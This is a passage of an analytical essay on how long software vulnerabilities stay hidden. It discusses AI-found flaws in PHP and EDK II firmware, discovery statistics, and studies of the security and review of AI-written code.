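On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two critical vulnerabilities. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that both involve requests that fail partway through. If a request reaches PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP can leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. The other flaw lets a later request use memory that belonged to an earlier one. Under the right conditions, a stranger could use either flaw to run code on a server.

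The two flaws are often associated with 2004, which would make them about 22 years old, but the evidence for that date is weak. *php2shell*, an account by Calif, the security company that reported the memory-limit flaw, begins in 2004 with a different flaw. The researcher Stefan Esser discovered that earlier flaw, which allowed the first known attack on PHP's memory limit. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes a rumour that attackers can run code on versions as far back as PHP 5, which was first released in 2004, but a rumour about affected versions does not establish when the flaws entered the code.

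The later history of the memory-limit flaw is clearer. According to Calif, someone reported in 2020 that long variables could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind, but the report attracted little attention. In 2024 the French company Quarkslab audited PHP. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes the audit as a two-month project that focused on the most critical code because money was short. While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory-limit flaw.

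By The PHP Foundation's account, developers suspected in 2024 that an attacker could exploit the problem, but they found no way to do it. They designed several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this a structural failure. Two news reports give conflicting descriptions of this period, both a little unfair. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes a two-year-old bug that had "stumped human developers". Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that PHP's officials took no action.

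PHP's developers had known of the bug for two years without knowing how to exploit it. Calif began its own audit on 30 July 2026, found a working attack within days, and reported it on 11 August. The Foundation then made the fix its top priority.

The flaw's hidden lifetime therefore has several possible end dates. The defect was known by 2024, and possibly by 2020. It was not proven to be a vulnerability until August 2026, and a measurement based on the code history would end at the fix in October.

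Calif's researchers had not expected to find anything critical, because they believed every major AI lab had already audited PHP. They attribute their success partly to guiding the AI with questions based on Esser's 2004 discovery. The Foundation had also arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, apparently without learning how serious the problem was, so that scan would have been weak evidence that PHP's memory handling was safe.

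The same Calif researcher had described another old PHP flaw in May, in Ryan A. (2026), *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP*. The flaw was in a function that researchers had searched repeatedly because it had caused so many vulnerabilities over the years.

### The flaw in EDK II

Most hardware makers base their firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts, on the open-source project EDK II. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a vulnerability in the EDK II code that loads an operating system over a network, which companies often do when they set up many servers. The code miscalculated the length of certain error messages, so an oversized message could overrun the memory reserved for it.

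An attacker needs no password but must reach the machine during the brief period when it is booting over the network. The attacker can then crash the machine or, with enough knowledge of its firmware, run code on it. In a laboratory, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unapproved operating system even though Secure Boot, which should prevent this, was switched on. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10.

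The first news reports said the flaw was 16 years old because they dated it to November 2010, when developers carried the mistake into the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's address system. Google and Anthropic traced it further back, to April 2008. The SZZ algorithm can misdate flaws in the same way when programmers have moved code.

As with OpenBSD's TCP code, experts had worked close to the flaw without noticing it. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that maintainers had revised the code four times and that auditors and fuzzing projects had examined it. In January 2024, researchers had announced nine other vulnerabilities in the same package. The package had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

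Google found the flaw in May 2026 with a Gemini-based system that checks suspected bugs against each other and tests whether an attacker could reach them. Anthropic found it in early September with an unreleased model given only the source code. TianoCore published its advisory on 22 October, and Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) followed on 30 November.

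Nobody had reported a real attack by early December, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary security software starts after the firmware and would have trouble detecting an attack that early.

### Backlog or shorter lifetimes

A new search tool can temporarily raise the average age of flaws at discovery, sometimes substantially, by exposing a backlog of old ones.

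In a hypothetical 20-year-old program, developers introduce 50 easy flaws and 10 hard ones every year. People find each easy flaw after about a year, but no existing method can detect the hard ones. The flaws people find are therefore about one year old on average, while the 200 hard flaws still in the program are 10 years old on average.

Now a new tool appears and finds half of the hard flaws in its first year. The average age at discovery becomes

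(50 × 1 + 100 × 10) / 150 = 7 years.

The average age of flaws at discovery has risen sevenfold because discovery improved. If the tool keeps finding half of the remaining hard flaws each year, the backlog will shrink and the average will eventually fall to just over a year. By then, people will find about 60 flaws a year, and the hard ones will no longer stay hidden indefinitely.

The real data for 2026 look like the start of such a transition, though they don't prove it. Lbath and colleagues found a jump in reports of old, severe flaws, which suggests that searchers are working through a backlog. The evidence from curl is mixed, with unusually young flaws in June and some very old ones in October. News coverage exaggerates the pattern because an 18-year-old flaw is more likely to make headlines than an 18-day-old one.

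There is less evidence that new flaws now have shorter lifetimes. This is plausible, since the same tools can examine code the day it is written, and Google's Big Sleep caught the SQLite error before its release. But because of censoring, it is too early to tell. Researchers would have to follow the flaws introduced in 2026 for several years and compare them with earlier groups after the same length of time. They would also have to account for the weaker tools with which earlier groups were searched at first.

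### When several people find the same flaw

Calif and OpenAI each reported the memory-limit flaw in PHP on 11 August. The security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it 13 days later. The EDK II flaw had apparently gone unreported for 18 years before Google and Anthropic found it about four months apart.

If defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools can presumably find them too. How likely this is depends on how independent the discoveries were, and in PHP's case they were not very independent. Calif was working in a programme run by OpenAI, which says that its model Sol helped to uncover the flaws, so both may have used the same model on the same code in the same weeks. The EDK II discoveries are better evidence because two competing companies used different models, though both may have examined the same package because of the nine earlier flaws.

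It also attracts attention when two groups find the same flaw, while nobody writes about the flaws that only one group found. The May scan of curl missed nearly all the vulnerabilities now known, so two AI searches of the same code can find few of the same flaws.

The number of searchers matters as much as the skill of each. Suppose that ten groups of attackers search a program, and that each independently has a 2.5% chance of finding a particular flaw within a year. The chance that at least one finds it is

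1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 22%.

If better models raise each group's chance to 15%, the chance that at least one group finds the flaw rises to 80%. In the example from Rescorla's argument, reporting a flaw starts to do more good than keeping it secret at that level. Earlier studies of rediscovery found much lower yearly rates, but they cover a period when a skilled search took weeks of human work. Searches that need less human work weaken the case for keeping vulnerabilities secret, at least for flaws that current models can recognise.

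They also make delays in fixing a known flaw more dangerous. OpenAI said that AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). That may be right, but Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patches and before rumours of the flaws spread on social media (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). The attacker could have found the flaws independently or learned of them from someone who knew about the coming fix, and the date alone isn't enough to tell which.

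### Finding a flaw and fixing it

The speed of repair varied far more between the three projects than the speed of discovery:

| Software | Found with AI | Fix published | Fix reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | By April 2026 | April 2026 | Through Mozilla's own update |
| PHP | 11 August or shortly before | 21 October | When each server's operator installs it |
| EDK II | May | 15 October | When each manufacturer releases new firmware and the owner installs it |

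Mozilla controls Firefox's code, releases and updates, and more than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Few projects have that many people. The PHP Foundation reports that PHP's security team published 15 CVEs between July and late October and also handled more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

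Two days after the fixes of 21 October, somebody publicly disclosed another serious PHP flaw. According to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, the developers were still preparing its fix on 19 November, almost four weeks later.

AI companies are also trying to speed up repairs. OpenAI announced tools for writing patches automatically in *Daybreak* (2026), and Anthropic's model wrote a fix for EDK II, with tests and versions for older releases, which researchers then checked. This saves work, but writing a patch wasn't the main obstacle in either PHP or EDK II. PHP's developers had several possible fixes in 2024 but couldn't choose one. EDK II's developers had a fix by mid-October, but each manufacturer still had to build it into the firmware for each model. The fixed versions from HPE, a large manufacturer, are dated 11 to 13 November, according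 to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). Anthropic expects the rollout to take months.

The official PHP patches cover only version 8.2 and later. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, or 15%, reported a version that the developers no longer support. Only 85,000 were running the newest releases available before the emergency patches. These figures count all servers found using PHP, whether or not an attacker could break into them. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might not receive a patch. The owners of unpatched systems face the harm from disclosure that Rescorla described.

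## AI-generated code with a short clean record

People wrote the decades-old flaws that AI models found in curl, PHP and EDK II, but AI now writes a growing share of new code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's statement that agents write 75% of its new code. Most AI-written code has been in use for months rather than decades, and its owners may take half a year without trouble as proof that it is sound.

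### What six clean months are worth

Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50% chance that a new program contains one serious vulnerability. Assume that hidden lifetimes are exponential with a mean of 4 years, roughly the figure for the 11 open-source projects. The chance that the vulnerability would surface within six months is

1 − e^(−0.5/4) ≈ 12%.

A program with the flaw would therefore still have a clean record 88% of the time, and a program without it always would. After six clean months, the chance that the flaw is there is

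(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

The owner has learned almost nothing. At this rate, getting the chance down to 5% would take nearly twelve clean years.

If people and tools search ten times as effectively, the mean lifetime falls to about five months, and 71% of such flaws surface within six months. A clean six-month record then lowers the chance that the code contains such a flaw from 50% to 22%. Lowering it to 5% takes a clean record of 14 months.

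| Search | Flaws that surface within six months | A 50% chance becomes | An 80% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as effective | 1% | 50% | 80% |
| Ordinary | 12% | 47% | 78% |
| Ten times as effective | 71% | 22% | 53% |

The last column matters if AI-written code is more likely to contain a serious flaw, and the rows matter if its flaws surface faster or more slowly than those in human code. An owner needs separate evidence on each question.

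Most of the calculation's assumptions favor new code. The 4-year mean comes from well-known projects that many people examine. A company's internal tool may get no security review, which would put it in the first row or below. The calculation also assumes that the owner hears about any discovery, but an attacker who finds the flaw may keep it secret.

Another assumption is that the search can detect the flaw. If there is an even chance that it can't, the tenfold search lowers the 50% only to 39%, and more searching of the same kind would never lower it below 33%.

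The example also assumes that the program has at most one flaw. If the program instead has either no serious flaws or ten, six clean months of ordinary searching lower the chance of ten from 50% to 22%, because any of the ten could have surfaced in that time. A short clean record is therefore decent evidence against a program full of flaws but poor evidence against a single flaw, which may be all an attacker needs.

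### Security flaws in controlled tests

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six models 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, they removed the code that had contained it and asked the models to write that code again, as a single function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether it resisted attack.

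The models produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 produced code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of the tasks, and the other models did so in 16.4% to 24.7%.

The researchers chose places where a serious mistake was possible and favoured difficult ones, so the result doesn't mean that three quarters of AI-written code is vulnerable. Because the original code had contained the vulnerability in all 150 cases, the test also can't show that AI does worse than people.

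The fact that code works is weak evidence that it is secure. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to write code for importing uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug that one of them exposed. The final code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. It used a file reader in a default mode that lets the uploaded file determine what kinds of objects the program creates, a flaw that ordinary users would probably never notice.

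The models did best on security problems that careful programming prevents. They avoided memory errors in 34% of attempts, but kept programs from revealing data they should withhold in only 0.7%, since the models had not been told which data to protect. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the share of results that were both working and secure by 16 to 22 percentage points for three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, so it still failed most tasks.

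Other tests give different rates. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the leading closed models of October 2026 wrote web applications that were both correct and secure in 56% to 59% of cases on the BaxBench benchmark. On SusVibes, which uses changes to real projects, the strongest models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on functional tests than on security tests. Among the thirteen models compared, those that were better at programming also wrote safer code, so the rates will probably improve. For now, the evidence doesn't justify starting with little suspicion of code that handles input from strangers.

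### Public vulnerabilities in AI-written code

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists AI-written vulnerabilities that have reached real users. It listed 78 between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them high or critical. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

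Vibe Security Radar traces published fixes back to earlier commits, much as SZZ does, and checks those commits for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a bot's email address or a line naming Claude as co-author. A language model then judges whether the commit caused the vulnerability. Vibe Security Radar reports that this method misses any tool that leaves no signature and any vulnerability without a public fix.

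The researchers could trace a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of those, a share that may be low partly because AI-written code was young and most of its flaws had had little time to surface. If those flaws had been in use for six months on average and follow the four-year curve, about 12% of them would be known. The monthly rise is also hard to interpret, because AI was writing more code, the existing code was getting older, and people were searching harder.

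Missing signatures are a problem for nearly all research on AI-written code, because developers can switch signatures off or edit them. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tried to recognise AI commits without signatures, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects. When their best detector flagged a commit as AI-written, it was right at most 33% of the time. They therefore treat the number of signed commits as a lower bound on AI activity. In studies that rely on signatures, the "human" commits also include unsigned AI work, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

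### How long AI-introduced defects survive

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used static analysis tools to compare code before and after each of 302,600 signed commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 projects. The tools found 484,366 problems introduced by these commits, and 22.7% of those the researchers could track were still in the latest version of the code.

The tools classed 89.3% of these issues as "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but are not defects in the usual sense. Another 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail, and 4.7% were security problems, many of them risky coding practices rather than proven vulnerabilities. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

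The survival rate hardly depended on age:

| Time since introduction | Problems still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The figures suggest that most problems disappear within weeks and the rest tend to stay, although the groups also differ in projects and tools. If problems disappeared at a constant rate, the oldest group would have the fewest left. A problem can disappear because someone deleted the surrounding code, without anyone noticing the mistake. The study covers only problems that existing tools can detect, which are presumably among the easier ones to find.

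Even obvious errors can last for weeks. In the web-scraping project Firecrawl, the AI assistant Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable. The function would crash whenever that line ran, but the error lasted 42 days.

Liu and colleagues had no human code for comparison. Studies that compare AI and human code disagree. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Within 30 days of acceptance, 4.5% of pull requests by AI agents needed a confirmed fix, and the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high as for human pull requests in the same projects. Half of the fixes within those 30 days came in the first week. These results could mean that AI introduces more bugs, that people find its bugs sooner, or both.

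*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used SZZ and found that AI commits were less likely than human commits to introduce bugs. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers undid Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, but undid OpenHands's commits 34% more often. When people fixed a bug, Claude Code had made the previous commit to the same file only a third as often as its share of commits would predict.

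That last result is weaker than it looks because it counts only fixes made by people. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the agent that wrote the code also made 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to it, while people made 89% of the fixes to human code. If both kinds of code had equally many bugs, counting only human fixes would give a ratio of about 0.30 / 0.89, again roughly a third. The two studies cover different projects, so the match is partly luck, but the bias is large enough to explain the finding.

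*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing pull requests by the same person in the same month at one company. After an AI-written pull request, the developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. These developers were busier in general, so the increase in bug fixes is not a clear sign of extra repairs.

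Other researchers measure how long lines of code stay unchanged. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed 854,139 lines in 88 ways to see why such studies conflict. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. Devin works on its own, and in 15 of 22 analyses across projects, people changed its code sooner than human code. That number fell to 3 when the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

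Xia and Miller found that AI-written lines needed bug fixes at 1.49 times the rate of human-written lines. When Rahman and colleagues re-examined that study with new data, the result depended on how they identified bug fixes. Whatever the method, an unchanged line may still contain a mistake that nobody has found.

None of this work shows how long vulnerabilities in AI-written code stay hidden, and the code is too new for anyone to have observed one that stayed hidden for four years.

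### Review on the day of writing

The best reason to expect shorter lifetimes is that an AI reviewer can examine every change before it reaches users. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 265 real changes to projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of the changes had introduced a vulnerability. Each reviewer received the change, its commit message and the rest of the code, with no hint about the flaw. It got credit only if another AI model judged that it had explained the cause.

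| Reviewer | Vulnerabilities found | Cost per change | Minutes per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 56% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

Three other models scored between 55% and 75%. The projects had accepted all of these changes, so any review they received had missed the flaw.

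If a reviewer who catches 74% of vulnerabilities finds none in a change, an initial 50% probability that the change contains one falls to 21%. Under the four-year curve, it would take more than five years without a discovered vulnerability to lower the probability that far.

In practice the comparison is less favourable. Somebody had eventually found all 265 flaws, so the reviewers would probably do worse on flaws in general. People also wrote much of this code, and AI-written flaws may differ. Reviewers also usually report something, even when the flaw has been fixed. Opus 5.5 raised at least one concern about 85% of the changes after the researchers had added the repair. Some of those concerns may have been valid, but a developer has to check them all before treating the review as clean.

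AI reviewers are also improving quickly. GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. Projects can rescan their code whenever a better model appears, which should shorten the time that flaws missed by the first review stay hidden.

### Volume, unfamiliar code and shared blind spots

Defects could also stay hidden longer because AI can write code much faster than people can read it. Liu and colleagues mention a compiler to which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines in a few weeks. A person reviewing 300 lines an hour would need about 1,700 hours to read them, or most of a working year. AI reviewers can keep up, but then the code's safety depends on which flaws they can recognise.

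There may also be no person who remembers why AI-generated code works as it does. Linux bugs lasted longer when someone other than their author fixed them, but that pattern has explanations besides unfamiliarity with the code. There is no good evidence yet on whether unfamiliarity makes AI-written flaws last longer. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that AI agents often repair their own code, so they may partly take over the author's role.

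Sun and colleagues found that AI models wrote vulnerable code more often when similar code elsewhere in the project was unsafe. They removed pieces of code from real C and C++ projects and asked five models to replace them. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether the similar code was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known vulnerability 91% of the time when the similar code was safe and 42% of the time when it was unsafe. The average drop across the five models was 35 percentage points. An old flaw can therefore lead a model to write new ones, which may stay hidden for the same reasons as the original.

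When the researchers asked the models to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the models identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. So the models could often recognize flaws they had failed to avoid while writing. A separate review step is worthwhile even with the same model, but it would miss about three in ten of these flaws.

Using a different model as the reviewer helps less than it would if models' errors were independent. In a test by Wu and colleagues, all six models failed the same 56% of tasks, compared with about 24% expected if their failures had been independent. The eight reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested all missed the same 23 vulnerabilities, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Shared training data could explain this overlap, but so could some flaws being hard for everyone to find. Under either explanation, clean reviews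 from all eight are much weaker evidence that code is safe than eight independent reviews would be.

### The curl rewrites in Rust

In autumn 2026, at least two groups published AI-written versions of curl in Rust. In one case, agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in just over three weeks. One of the rewrites reportedly cost $8,600.

Stenberg finds the rewrites fascinating but doubts their value. He argues that the agents could produce them because AI models had trained on curl's code for years and because curl has excellent documentation and thousands of tests. He describes curl as "the result of time", meaning decades of use, feedback and corrections. While the agents worked, curl's developers made more than 200 bug fixes that the rewrites lack.

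This is a good argument about maintenance, but as an argument about safety it needs a qualification. People removed the 25-year-old flaws from curl by searching for them, not just by letting time pass, and they could search a rewrite too. Their searches of the C code don't automatically carry over, though, because a rewrite can contain new mistakes that nobody has had a chance to find. By the earlier calculation, a clean first month would lower a 50% suspicion to 49.5%, and only if people searched the new program as hard as an established one.

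A rewrite may also copy old mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability. Passing curl's tests would not rule this out, because the original curl passed them while it had the same flaws.

Rust prevents most memory errors from the first day, so no one has to find them. By Stenberg's count, this would have prevented only 14 of the 81 curl vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026. That share probably understates the benefit, because the year's one high-severity flaw was a memory error. Still, a Rust version could have the other 67, and it would start with almost no track record to show whether it did.

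### What could replace waiting

A clean record is useful only as evidence that someone would have found a flaw if one existed. To measure the chance of discovery more directly, developers could start by recording, for each search, which model or tool examined which version of the code, what instructions it had, how long it ran, and what it found. Without such records, six months without a reported flaw could mean that the code was searched carefully a thousand times or not at all.

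How many vulnerabilities a search finds depends on more than the money and time spent on it. When Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 sol inside OpenAI's security review tool, the cost rose about fivefold and the share of vulnerabilities found fell by 8 percentage points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. A similar tool from Anthropic raised Opus 5.5's share by 8 points at about ten times the cost.

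Planted bugs can show how well a search works. Developers add known bugs to a copy of the program, have someone search it without telling them where the bugs are, and count how many turn up. If the planted bugs are as hard to find as the real ones, then

total real bugs ≈ real bugs found × planted bugs / planted bugs found.

If the searchers find 15 of 20 planted bugs and 6 real ones, the estimated number of real bugs is 6 × 20 / 15 = 8, so about two remain. If they find 15 planted bugs and no real ones, the search probably misses about a quarter of such bugs, and an estimated 50% chance of one serious flaw before the search falls to 20% afterward.

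The weak point is the assumption that planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones. In Yang and colleagues' test, the four best models each found at least 90% of the vulnerabilities that nearly all the other models found, but only 48% to 57% of those that few others found. A team that planted only easy bugs would therefore greatly overestimate how thorough its search was. Reintroducing real flaws from a project's past is probably better than inventing new ones. However, the published fixes may be in a model's training data, and flaws that were found once may be easier to find than those still hidden.

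Planted bugs can also show whether a security test works. When a test had never raised an alarm, Sun and colleagues added vulnerabilities to programs to make sure that it could. Many of the tests that Wu and colleagues started from checked the source code instead of attacking the program, and some could pass vulnerable code if a comment contained the text of the repair. Wu and colleagues therefore pasted each repair into the vulnerable code as a comment, which doesn't change how the program runs, and required their security tests to fail this version.

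Additional reviewers help most when they work differently from the existing ones. The three best models in Yang and colleagues' test together found 90% of the vulnerabilities, but would have found 99% if their errors had been independent. Adding the other five models raised the total only to 91%. Anthropic's review tool, which used one of the same models in a different way, found six of the 23 vulnerabilities that all eight had missed. However, each of those six reports contained at least 14 findings, so someone would have had to pick out the right one. A fuzzer or a human expert might add more than another language model, because they are less likely to miss the same vulnerabilities.

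A valid proof about a program is as strong on the first day as after ten years, and AI has made such proofs much easier to write. But a proof covers only what is in its specification, and the models' most common mistakes in Wu and colleagues' test broke rules that nobody had written down. Before anyone can prove that a program never reveals private data, someone has to specify which data is private. Giving the model that rule before it writes the code might also prevent some of these mistakes.
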